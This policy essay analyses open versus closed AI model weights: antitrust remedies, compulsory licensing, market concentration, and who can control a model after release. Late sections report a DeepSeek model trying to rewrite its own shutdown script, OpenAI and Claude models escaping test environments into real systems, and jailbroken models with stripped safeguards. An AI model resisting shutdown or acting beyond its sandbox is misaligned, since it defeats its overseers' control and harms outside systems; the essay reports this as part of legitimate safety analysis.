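AI companies can qualify too. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) names OpenAI among the companies that should have no trouble renewing their qualification each year. It explains that chatbots became a serious threat to ordinary search engines during the case, and that Google should not be able to extend its dominance to them. Under the judgment, Google must share data that would help a rival build a product, but it does not have to disclose its algorithms, its ranking signals or its "post-trained LLMs", the finished language models.

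To qualify, a competitor has to meet data security standards, accept regular audits, show a plan to compete and pose no risk to American national security. Google asked for the yearly renewal, and the government opposed it as red tape. Mehta sided with Google, reasoning that an audit may find misuse only after the damage is done. That reasoning is stronger for model weights, because a thief could keep using a copy after the regulator had expelled the host that lost it.

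In 2026 the court and the parties were still working out how to carry out the judgment. The court appointed the first three of five members of a technical committee on 21 January (U.S. Department of Justice, *Status Report*, 2026). On 7 May Mehta refused to suspend data sharing during the appeal because the sharing was still months away (MLex, 2026). The government must give 45 days' notice before any rival gets access, so that Google can ask again. In August the two sides were still negotiating legal protection for the committee's staff, according to their joint report (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026). Google has also complained that the enforcers' proposals go beyond the judgment (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

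Both sides have appealed and jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Google wants the appeals court to overturn the monopoly finding, and the enforcers want the court to ban Google from paying to be the default. Mehta had refused to ban those payments because a ban would hurt companies that depend on them. He had also refused to order the sale of Google's Chrome browser. State enforcers reply that Google can use the profits of its past conduct to buy the next round of defaults, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. This is the weakness the Bell study identified, since a rival with better data still needs a way to reach users.

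In July 2026 European regulators also issued binding rules that require Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines and with chatbots that search the web (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*). The rules provide for daily records, five years of access and prices based on cost. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, reports that Google failed to win terms that would have removed most of the distinct searches from the data. Tech Policy Press' *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* argues that Google used its discretion to undermine earlier, similar duties in Europe, which is a reason to specify such details in advance.

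### Would a frontier model meet the same conditions?

Compulsory licences helped most when somebody else could already make the product. American chemical companies could use German patents, though sometimes with difficulty, and Indian factories could supply Thailand and Brazil. Companies with data centres could likewise run a licensed frontier model soon after receiving the weights, as 18 did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. But a government's threat to license a closed model would be less credible than Brazil's threats to drug companies, because no outside company can make the same model without the developer's weights. Competing open-weight models put some of the same pressure on the developer's prices as a credible threat would.

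If a licensee only wants to run the model, know-how is easier to transfer than it was with dyes, because the weights contain everything the model has learned. Building a better model takes know-how that the weights don't contain. The transistor spread partly because Bell Labs taught other companies how to make it and because some of its scientists left to start or join new ones. If a licence covered only the weights, licensees would depend on engineers who changed jobs for the know-how to build a better model.

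The gains that Moser, Watzinger and their colleagues measured came from people who built on the licensed inventions. A company that received a model's weights could do the same, for example by adapting the model to medicine or engineering. Letting companies only resell the developer's service is the safer design for licensed access, but it would give them little more freedom to experiment than an ordinary customer has.

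Bell's compulsory licences worked in industries that the decree barred it from entering, so similar licences may work less well for AI developers that compete with their customers. Anthropic, for example, competes with programming tools such as Windsurf that rely on Claude. If a compulsory licence left Anthropic in charge of running the model, the company could favour its own tool with faster service or earlier access to new versions. A ban like Bell's would stop an AI developer from selling applications, and American courts have been reluctant to go that far. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reported that federal enforcers had failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies.

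Timing is the hardest condition to meet. The Bell and German licences applied to inventions that already existed, so they could not discourage anyone from making them. Bell's patents had an average of 7.5 years left to run in 1956, which gave licensees time to use them. A frontier model has a much shorter commercial life. If its profits halve every six months, as in the earlier example, a licence granted 18 months after release covers a model earning an eighth of its original profits. The Google case took more than five years from complaint to final judgment.

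A government could avoid the delay with a standing rule that covered every new model from the day of its release, but then developers and investors would expect the licence and plan for low royalties. None of the studies of invention measured the effect of an expected licence in a market large enough to matter to the owner. Canada's licences were predictable for more than twenty years, but drug companies could earn their return in other countries. A rule in the United States would cover a frontier developer's home market and a large part of its revenue.

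A small country could adopt the same rule with little effect on the incentive to train models, but it would have trouble getting the weights. When Thailand licensed Kaletra, it could buy copies from India, and Abbott could only hold back its newer drugs. An AI developer that objected to a licence could close its service in that country and keep the weights on servers abroad.

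## Who profits when the weights are free

By Teece's reasoning, publishing a model's weights would shift the profit to whoever owns the complementary assets, such as chips, data centres and a customer base. Open release might then move income from one group of large companies to another.

### The assets that stay scarce

In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj doubt that patents or secrecy can keep capable newcomers out of AI for long, because engineers change jobs and models leak. They still predict that a few large companies will dominate the making of general-purpose models, because those companies control six things a successful model needs: computing for training, the capacity to serve customers, safety procedures, trusted benchmarks, private training data and feedback from users.

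Computing power is the clearest example of an advantage that a company keeps after releasing its weights. In early 2024 Meta planned to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year, worth about $10 billion at retail prices. Even if Meta published the weights of the models it trained on them, it alone would decide how to train the next ones. Safety procedures could also favor large companies if governments made them compulsory, since large companies can spread the cost over more customers. Azoulay and colleagues compare this to the EU's privacy law, after which the market for web services became more concentrated.

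After Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023, outsiders produced improved versions within weeks, and by the end of that year 30% of new language models from start-ups and academic groups descended from Llama. The free weights helped people experiment but did not weaken the leading companies much, as customers kept flocking to the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West were more critical in *Nature* in 2024. They accepted that open models let people inspect, reuse and extend AI systems, but found that openness alone does not change the concentration of power in the industry. They added that large companies had co-opted many open-source software projects and could use talk of open AI in the same way.

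The record since 2024 partly supports Azoulay and colleagues' prediction that the large technology companies would confine most newcomers to building applications. xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot have all trained models at or near the frontier, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which lead the market with Google, are also relatively new companies. But nearly all of these companies depend on larger ones for money or computing. Large technology companies own part of Anthropic, for example, and Alibaba and Tencent have invested in Moonshot.

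### Why scale favours a few model-makers

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) explains why model-making may also become more concentrated. Training is a large fixed cost, and one model can serve many industries, so a company with more customers can spread the cost further. Spending on computing for frontier training had been growing about threefold a year. If the market grows more slowly than that, it can support fewer and fewer developers.

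In an invented example, six companies each spend $10 billion on a new model and split $60 billion of gross profit equally, so they all break even. If training costs then triple each round while total profit doubles, the number of companies that can break even falls quickly.

| Round | Cost of a competitive model | Gross profit for all developers | Developers the market can support |
|---|---|---|---|
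| 1 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 |
| 2 | $30 billion | $120 billion | 4 |
| 3 | $90 billion | $240 billion | 2 |

If profit tripled too, there would still be room for six. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether training costs or expected profits will grow faster.

They also describe a feedback loop in which the laboratory with the best internal model uses it to build the next one sooner and so pulls further ahead. The Interconnects essay says it is overblown to claim that this will give closed laboratories an unassailable advantage. Network effects, which helped a few social media companies dominate, matter less here because a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else joins.

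In November 2024 the market for AI models looked competitive. Korinek and Vipra counted 16 laboratories whose models had overtaken the original GPT-4, which had been alone at the top a little over a year earlier. OpenAI had cut the price of its GPT-4 models' output by 92% in under 20 months. Many observers thought the leading laboratories' prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Companies sometimes price this low because they hope to dominate later, as several internet platforms did, so low prices in a young market are weak evidence that competition will last.

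Open weights lower the cost of catching up, since a newcomer can adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch, but they also reduce the profit that pays for training. If free models took half of the $60 billion in the first round, only three developers could break even instead of six. Azoulay and colleagues argue that a large company that gives its model away shrinks its competitors' profits, which may push their efforts into applications. Free weights can therefore let more companies use models but leave fewer able to pay for new ones, unless someone with another source of income funds them.

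### How open-source software made money

Open-source software has had the same problem for decades, since anyone may copy the code. In 2002 the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole explained why people and companies write it anyway. Programmers gain a reputation that helps them find better jobs. A company gains if releasing code for free raises its other profits by more than the profit it gives up on the code, and it gives up least if it was already losing to a market leader.

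Users have gained enormously, though there is no agreed figure for how much. *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, estimates what it would cost to replace the most widely used packages. The Decoder reports that the researchers combined a survey of code inside companies' products with data on the code that runs companies' websites. They estimated that writing every package once would cost $4.15 billion, but that the total would be $8.8 trillion if each company had to write every package it uses. Companies spent about $3.4 trillion on software in 2020, and the researchers concluded that without open source, companies would have to spend about 3.5 times as much.

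In *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"* (2024), the software developer Chad Whitacre objects to the comparison, pointing out that if free code disappeared, most companies would buy a replacement instead of writing their own. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou used that assumption in an appendix, with a single firm rewriting each package and charging for it, and got $177 million. On that figure, the extra spending would be almost nothing.

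Whitacre is right that companies would not actually pay $8.8 trillion. That figure measures duplicated work that sharing makes unnecessary. But the $177 million isn't a good measure of the benefit either, because people who would pay far more than the price of a package also gain from it. The lowest and highest estimates both leave out what users earn with the software. The study does establish that people wrote the code once, at a cost of a few billion dollars, and that a very large number of companies use it without paying them.

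Some of those companies built large businesses on it. *The Digital Economy Runs on Open Source. Here's How to Protect It* (Lifshitz-Assaf and Nagle) reports that the open-source programs Apache and Nginx run more than 60% of the world's websites, and that Kubernetes, also open source, powers cloud computing. *The Structural Case for Open-Source AI*, an investment memo by Gee (2026), traces where the income went. Oracle used to charge for its database by the processor. When the free database MySQL became good enough for many websites, Amazon began to charge for running it. Red Hat sold support for the free operating system Linux. Customers paid Amazon and Red Hat to keep the software working, although the code was free.

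Linux was free but failed to displace Windows on office computers, because people had chosen Windows for its applications, file formats and familiarity, which free code did not replace. Gee infers that open weights will displace closed services only where another company runs the model reliably, and that customers with the most to lose from an error will keep paying closed developers. That prediction fits the marketplaces described earlier, where open models handle most of the tokens and closed models bring in most of the money.

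The analogy with software is limited because thousands of programmers can each improve a part of Linux, but nobody can contribute a weekend's work to a training run. Gee replies that several independent laboratories, each publishing what it learned, can together explore more ideas than one closed company. That may be true of methods, but each laboratory still has to pay for its own training.

### Giving away one layer to sell the next

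Two products are complements if people use them together, so that a lower price for one raises demand for the other. A company that sells one therefore gains when the other becomes cheaper. In one of Gee's two historical cases, Intel made most of the world's personal computer processors in the mid-1990s and wanted cheaper computers so that people would buy more of them. Cutting its own processor prices would have cost it money on every sale. Instead it began making motherboards, the circuit boards that hold the processor, and with about 15% of that market it forced other makers to lower their prices.

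Google gave away Android, its phone operating system, for a related reason. Apple controlled the iPhone and could keep raising the price Google paid to be its default search engine. By giving Android to phone makers and sharing advertising income with them, Google secured a way to reach users without going through Apple.

The hypothetical model from earlier sells 300 million units at $5 each and 400 million at its running cost of $1. Suppose that 30 cents of that dollar is the chipmaker's profit. The chipmaker then earns $90 million if the model is closed and $120 million if the weights are free. The $30 million gain would not justify spending $1 billion on training. To profit from such a gift, a chipmaker would need a much larger market, or free models that increase use far more than this.

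Nvidia has such a market. Gee reports that it has committed $26 billion to developing open-weight models. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) put its latest quarterly revenue at $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres, and its net income at $65.3 billion. At that rate, data-centre sales come to about $430 billion a year. If extra sales were as profitable as current ones, Nvidia would recover the $26 billion by selling about 11% more to data centres for one year, or a little over 2% more in each of five years. This assumes that open models cause the extra sales, which is hard to prove while customers already buy as many chips as they can get.

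Companies that host open models gain from free weights because they don't have to share their income with a developer, but their competitors can host the same models. Large cloud companies have an advantage because they can also sell storage, security and other software to their hosting customers.

Meta had no chips or cloud computing to sell. Korinek and Vipra give two reasons why it released Llama. Meta earns its money from advertising, so giving away a model did not undercut its main business. It had also started late, and the first Llama was clearly weaker than the best closed models, so charging for it would have attracted few customers. Meta still protected itself from its closest competitors by excluding companies with more than 700 million monthly users from the licence.

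The Chinese laboratories have different business models. Alibaba releases its Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud service, much as Nvidia's open models help sell its chips. DeepSeek is a subsidiary of a hedge fund and did not raise money from outside investors until 2026, according to Gee. Moonshot has no large cloud business, so it depends on its short head start and its licence terms. The complementary-assets theory therefore explains Alibaba's openness well and Moonshot's poorly.

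### What developers expect from openness

In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to estimate what companies gain when they release a model. They studied 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. All 95 had public weights, so the researchers scored how open each one was in other respects, such as its licence, its training data and how easily others could adapt it. They measured adoption by counting the new models that outsiders built from each release on Hugging Face.

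In one economic model, a developer weighs three effects of being more open. More outsiders adopt its AI model now, which helps it sell other services. Competitors can also learn from the release, which hurts the developer. Finally, outsiders' adaptations, test results and fault reports help the developer improve its next model, which attracts more users later.

Jamison and Yu found that the short-term benefits of releasing a model covered less than half of the immediate cost, and they conclude that companies release models mainly for the later gains. In their data, each additional 100 adaptations of a model was associated with a rise of 0.05 in the quality of its successor, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a large effect compared with the typical score of about 0.17, but the average model in that part of the study had only 24 adaptations.

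The result depends heavily on a cost that nobody can observe. Jamison and Yu assumed a value for each adopter, then chose the cost of openness that would make companies' actual decisions sensible. When they later estimated the value of an adopter from the data, it was about a hundredth of what they had assumed. They repeated the calculation to make the two agree, but the results did not converge. The long-term gains are therefore partly whatever short-term gains don't explain about the companies' behaviour. Prestige, recruitment, national policy or mistaken forecasts could account for some of that remainder.

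Their comparison between companies is more informative. Qwen was the only one of four developers with a short-term gain that they could distinguish from zero, which they attribute to its efforts to win users quickly. The result also fits Teece's theory, since Alibaba has a cloud business that earns money as soon as people use Qwen.

Openness also helped the adoption of weaker models more than that of stronger ones. Their estimates imply that more openness raised adoption for models with a quality score below about 0.43 and lowered it for models above that. One possible reason is that the strongest models need so much hardware that few outsiders can run or adapt them. A theoretical and empirical paper by Habibi, which Jamison and Yu cite, finds that companies have less reason to release a model openly as it approaches the frontier, because they could earn more by selling access to it.

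The two-period model by Xu and colleagues also shows why the same company might open up, close and open up again. When a developer publishes information and tools that help a business adapt the developer's model, the business can also switch to a rival more easily. If the business learns little from using the model, it will leave anyway, so the developer publishes everything and charges a high fee while it can. If the business learns a moderate amount, the developer publishes less to keep it from leaving. If the business learns a lot, that experience is enough to keep it, so the developer can lower its fee and publish more again.

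In the same model, a government subsidy for using AI can backfire because the developer may raise its fee by more than the subsidy and publish less, leaving the business worse off. Xu and colleagues did not test these results on real companies, but their analysis gives a reason not to treat openness as a fixed trait of a developer.

A company that has caught up with its competitors has more to lose by giving its model away, and Meta's behaviour bears this out. It released Llama weights through 2025, but in April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark through its own applications and a paid service, without releasing the weights. In 2024, Azoulay and colleagues wondered whether Meta would stay open once openness conflicted with its other goals, and compared it to Google, which tightened its control over parts of Android.

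Not all companies have followed Meta. OpenAI moved slightly the other way in August 2025, when it released the gpt-oss models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence while keeping its best models closed. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 even though it scored within three points of Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's index. Users of open models should expect individual suppliers to stop releasing them, and ask how many others would remain.

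### Concentration from chips to applications

*Contested Ground* (2025), a paper from the consultancy Charles River Associates, finds that the AI industry is more concentrated in the layers that supply inputs, such as chips, than in those closer to the final user. It also finds that companies buying AI tend to use several suppliers at once, probably because they remember being tied to one in earlier waves of technology.

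| Layer | Evidence on concentration | What open weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia had about 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips, by an estimate from early 2024 | More people run models, so demand for chips may rise |
| Cloud and hosting | A few very large companies and many specialists; 18 companies offered Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 | More companies can sell the same model |
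| Models | The four largest American laboratories took 89% of spending on Vercel's gateway in July 2026 | Prices fall for ordinary work, and developers earn less to pay for training |
| Applications | Many companies, which often buy from several developers | Companies can adapt a model and choose who runs it |

The figures are not directly comparable. The chip estimate is old and excludes the processors Google designs for itself, and Vercel's customers are mostly software developers.

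Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers, has so far earned far more profit than the developers have. Its net income in its latest quarter was more than six times OpenAI's quarterly revenue. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Anthropic also made an operating loss in the first half of the year.

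But Nvidia's profits depend partly on money that investors have put into AI companies in the hope of later returns. If those returns disappoint, spending on chips will fall. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also design their own chips, which gives them some protection from the company's prices and could reduce Nvidia's share.

Application companies have used open weights to gain some independence from closed developers. Cursor built its Composer 2 programming model on Moonshot's Kimi, and Airbnb chose Qwen over ChatGPT for its customer service agent, according to Gee. Neither company had to train a large model from scratch. If a closed developer cut off such a company's access to its models, as Anthropic did with Windsurf, the company could still run an open one.

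### Whether free weights reduce concentration or move it

For the hypothetical model, the developer earns $1.2 billion above running costs at a price of $5. If it releases the weights and hosts compete, the price falls to $1 and the $1.2 billion goes to users as lower prices. The chipmaker gains only $30 million, so in this case open weights mostly remove a concentrated profit instead of moving it to another company.

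That result assumes that hosts can get all the chips they need. Suppose instead that there is only enough computing for 300 million units, while users would want 400 million at $1. The price then has to stay above $3, where the second group stops buying, to bring demand down to supply. The owners of chips and data centres earn more than $2 a unit above running costs, or over $600 million in total. The developer's profit has moved to them, and the second group still buys nothing.

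The second case is closer to the market of 2026. Nvidia kept about 56 cents of each dollar of revenue as net income, which a company facing close competitors could hardly do. As long as computing stays scarce, open weights will reduce the power of model developers, but much of the saving will go to an industry that is at least as concentrated. If the supply of chips catches up with demand or more companies design good ones, users will keep more of the saving.

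Free weights spread control over how people use and adapt models, even when they do not spread the profit. Interconnects forecasts that the leading closed laboratories will become an oligopoly like today's cloud companies, and that the businesses around open models will earn more in total, divided among many companies. That is plausible for hosting and applications, but less convincing for training new frontier models, which only a few companies can afford and which open release makes harder to fund.

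Reducing concentration therefore requires addressing access to computing as well as to weights. Azoulay and colleagues prefer sharing expensive infrastructure to forcing companies to license their models. They suggest that public research agencies could negotiate with the largest companies for computing in bulk and divide it among universities and start-ups. The US National Science Foundation supports a similar project, the National Deep Inference Fabric, which gives researchers remote access to the machines they need to study open models.

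## Who can control a model after release

When a developer freely releases a model's weights, more people can decide how to use the model, and the developer can no longer control their choices. If the model can break into computer networks, someone may need to refuse a customer or shut the model down, and whether anyone can depends on who holds the weights.

### Five controls

| Control | Developer's own service | Licensed hosts | Published weights |
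|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only once |
| Refuse a user | Yes | Yes, if the hosts cooperate | No, though each host can refuse its own customers |
| Watch for misuse | Yes | Hosts see the requests | Hosts see only their own customers |
| Fix a fault | Every customer gets the new version | Hosts must install the new version | The old version stays in use |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | Yes, by ending the licence | No |

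Any developer can test a model before release and hold it back. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Open and closed release differ in what the developer can do about a problem it discovers after release.

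Users can lose access to a hosted model within hours. Anthropic received the American government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026. Willison (2026) was sending Fable a short message every minute to see when it would stop answering, and lost access at 9:59pm.

The same speed lets a government act on weak grounds. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. Anthropic lost sales because of the order, so its account may be biased, but the government could impose the order without first proving its case in public.

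### What publication gives up

Some of a hosted model's safeguards are filters on the developer's servers, so they aren't included in the weights. Others come from training the model to refuse certain requests, and people with the weights can weaken or remove that training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that users can do this by accident when they adapt a model to a new task, and that standard tests often miss the change.

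The safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's server-side filters and in 12% with them, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Anyone who runs the downloaded weights has to add their own filters or do without.

A licence that forbids harmful uses is a poor substitute for control over a released model. Özcan and colleagues note that Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's open models although the licence prohibited it.

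Publishing a model's weights also can't be undone, which makes waiting valuable. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of turning out to be dangerous. Publishing its weights would bring users $1 billion of benefit, while offering it as a service would bring them $700 million. If the model is dangerous, it would do $20 billion of harm once public, but only $1 billion as a service, because the developer would notice and switch it off. The expected value is then minus $1 billion for publishing and plus $600 million for the service. With these benefits and harms, publishing is the better choice only if the chance of danger is below about 1.6%. A developer that starts with the service can still publish later, when it knows more.

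If an equally dangerous model is already available to download, attackers would use that one, so keeping the new model on a server would prevent little harm and would cost users $300 million.

### The lead as a safety margin

Supporters of closed frontier models argue that these models' lead over open ones, about four to seven months in hacking ability, gives defenders time to prepare. A closed developer finds out what its new model can do, shows it to the people who maintain important software, and lets them fix the weaknesses it finds. On this view, the worst weaknesses are fixed by the time an open model can find them.

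In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

Partners that owned the affected code made quick progress. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Businesses that used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

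Open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain, have been much slower to fix flaws. By 22 May, the company had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects, which had fixed 97 (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, almost seven months after the launch, it had reported 5,087 to 680 projects, which had fixed 629 (Anthropic, 2026). Reported flaws without a known fix had roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. At the pace of those five months, about 100 fixes a month, that backlog would take nearly four years to clear.

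That reading of the figures is pessimistic. Some of the reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before the details become public. Anthropic doesn't hear about every fix, and maintainers will reasonably decide to leave some flaws alone. Many flaws are also less serious than the model rated them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for the security firm VulnCheck and found that Claude rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

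Outsiders have also had trouble checking the programme's results. About five months in, Garrity counted 202 fixed flaws in the company's detailed ledger, while the company claimed 421 on its summary page. The security expert Bruce Schneier had complained earlier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic withheld details and expected people to trust it (Schneier, 2026). Keeping unfixed flaws secret is sensible because publishing them would help attackers, but it means that the best evidence for the safety-margin argument comes from a company that benefits from that argument.

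The main constraint is the human labour needed to check reports and write fixes. By November the models had flagged 37,966 possible vulnerabilities, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 and judged 94.2% of those to be real. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. A longer lead would therefore help open-source projects less than paying more people to do this work. Anthropic has since said it will steadily shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

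A fix also protects nobody until users install it. In biology, as Amodei points out, a defence can take years.

The lead also starts at different times for different skills. According to an article in Lawfare, an independent evaluation found that the open model Kimi K2.5 was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The closed models in the comparison were at most about two months older. Defenders may have half a year to prepare for one kind of attack and almost no time for another.

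### What attackers used in 2026

On 3 November, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents over the coming months. At the time, defenders were fixing flaws at a record pace. The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month, and experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

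Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" in attacks using AI since September. It attributed the falling cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking software, which attackers combined with cheap open models or with access to closed models from illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

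This evidence counts somewhat against both regimes. Open models gave attackers a cheap tool that no developer could switch off. Developers of closed models could refuse customers, but resellers sold the models to people those developers would have refused. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) also found underground markets selling jailbroken models, whose safeguards users have bypassed. The NCSC did not say how many attackers used each route, so its finding can't show which regime contributed more.

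It also suggests that the safety margin was of limited use against these particular attacks. Organisations that had left old weaknesses open were vulnerable to ordinary tools used faster and more persistently. They needed to install fixes that already existed, and giving software makers a head start would not have done that for them.

The margin may matter more in future. On 1 December the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, in which the testers had planted no flaw. The NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to install fixes within hours (KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026)).

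### When the closed developer loses control

Keeping the weights on a guarded server does not guarantee control over what the model does. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July had escaped from a test environment. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had ignored evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

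These models did their damage before or outside ordinary release, so closing accounts or filtering customers' use would not have prevented it. A closed developer's advantage is that it can correct the model, repair the test environment and stop further runs everywhere. But more internal testing of powerful models also means more chances for an accident, and outsiders depend on the company to discover and report it.

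Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic can monitor only its own models for misuse, and that skilled attackers may choose an open model or another provider for that reason. So a closed developer's reports of the misuse it has caught probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing.

### When only a few hold the strongest models

If every strong model were closed, anyone who controlled the developers would control the models. The American order in June, for instance, barred foreigners, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using Fable and Mythos. Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreigners' access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones (AsiaOne).

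If only one company or state has the strongest hacking model, it can also use the model to attack. Project Glasswing shows how many software flaws it might know about. By November, Anthropic's models had listed about 38,000 possible flaws in open-source software, and the company had told the maintainers about roughly 5,000 of them. Many of the rest may be trivial or mistaken, but an intelligence agency or a thief would still value such a list.

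Open models limit this power. Defenders elsewhere can use them to search their own software for vulnerabilities without anyone's permission, and a country that loses access to foreign services can still run them. But the best open models are months behind, so they can't match what a leading laboratory or its government can do in the meantime. They also don't let outsiders examine models that the laboratories have not released.

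An essay in Lawfare argues that the United States is wrong to think it can capture most of AI's economic gains by reserving its best models for itself. Just Security argues that ending American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push governments, universities and start-ups towards Chinese models. Both arguments are stronger for ordinary uses than for dangerous ones. For example, a university in Kenya can have a model to adapt to local languages without anyone publishing the weights of the model that is best at hacking.

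Governments can reduce the danger of sole control by agreeing on limits. The United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons decisions, and in September they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI, according to AsiaOne. These steps are modest and don't let either country inspect the other's models.

### Vetted users and staged release

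Vetted access lets a developer share a dangerous capability with defenders while keeping the weights. Anthropic chose Glasswing's first partners because they build or maintain software that many others depend on, so each fix could protect very many people. Anthropic also runs a program that lets security professionals use its publicly available models without some of the safeguards.

The developer decides who is trustworthy, though, and large companies are easier to vet than a volunteer who maintains one important program. Most of the open-source maintainers who received reports did not have the model. If a vetted user passes on its access or suffers a break-in, unvetted people get the capability too. A developer can limit the harm by monitoring how each partner uses the model.

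Staged release starts with such a group and widens it as evidence comes in. Anthropic did roughly this in 2026, releasing Mythos Preview to selected partners in April and Fable 5 to the public by June. Before the public launch, the company, government testers and outside groups spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. They found no method that worked broadly, but Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would. It therefore required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to detect and study successful attacks, and it lost some goodwill as a result.

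Anthropic's staged release stopped at a hosted service, so the company could still reverse each step. Publishing the weights would be a final, irreversible stage and needs stronger evidence. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers publish an advanced model's weights only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively reduce the risks. The proposal doesn't settle how much evidence is enough when testers can't foresee every way people will modify a model.

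Another kind of rule is based on added risk, meaning how much more harm people could do with a new model than with those they can already download. It avoids the pointless restriction in the earlier example, where attackers already had an equivalent model. But it lets the least cautious developer set the standard. Once one laboratory has published a dangerous model, every other laboratory can publish an equally dangerous one and truthfully say that it adds little risk. A series of releases can also greatly increase the harm people could do with public models, even if each release looks harmless compared with the one before.

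### How DeepSeek decides

DeepSeek's risk policy, published in summary on 3 December 2026, combines these approaches. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. DeepSeek assesses the hosted service and the release of weights separately, so a model approved for its website does not automatically qualify for download.

DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models on each of the four risks. A model can therefore be in a low tier for manipulation and a high tier for cyberattacks.

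| Tier | The model's ability in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | As for L2, and the analysis must show a documented gap between the remaining risk and the red line |

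A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept. If the remaining risk is too high, the company can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability (凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026)). Before publishing any model, it tests the model without the filters on its servers, since users who download the weights won't have them. For L2 models it also considers a phased rollout.

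The policy's most useful feature is testing the model in the form in which strangers will run it. A developer that tested only its filtered service could easily underestimate what people can do with the weights. The policy also distinguishes a model's ability to deceive from its tendency to do so, and DeepSeek tests for both.

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and it has not promised to publish its full analysis of the most capable models. The ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and it invites outside experts when needed (刘). ChinaTechNews reports that the teams that test models are separate from those that manage releases, but both work for the company that wants to release the model.

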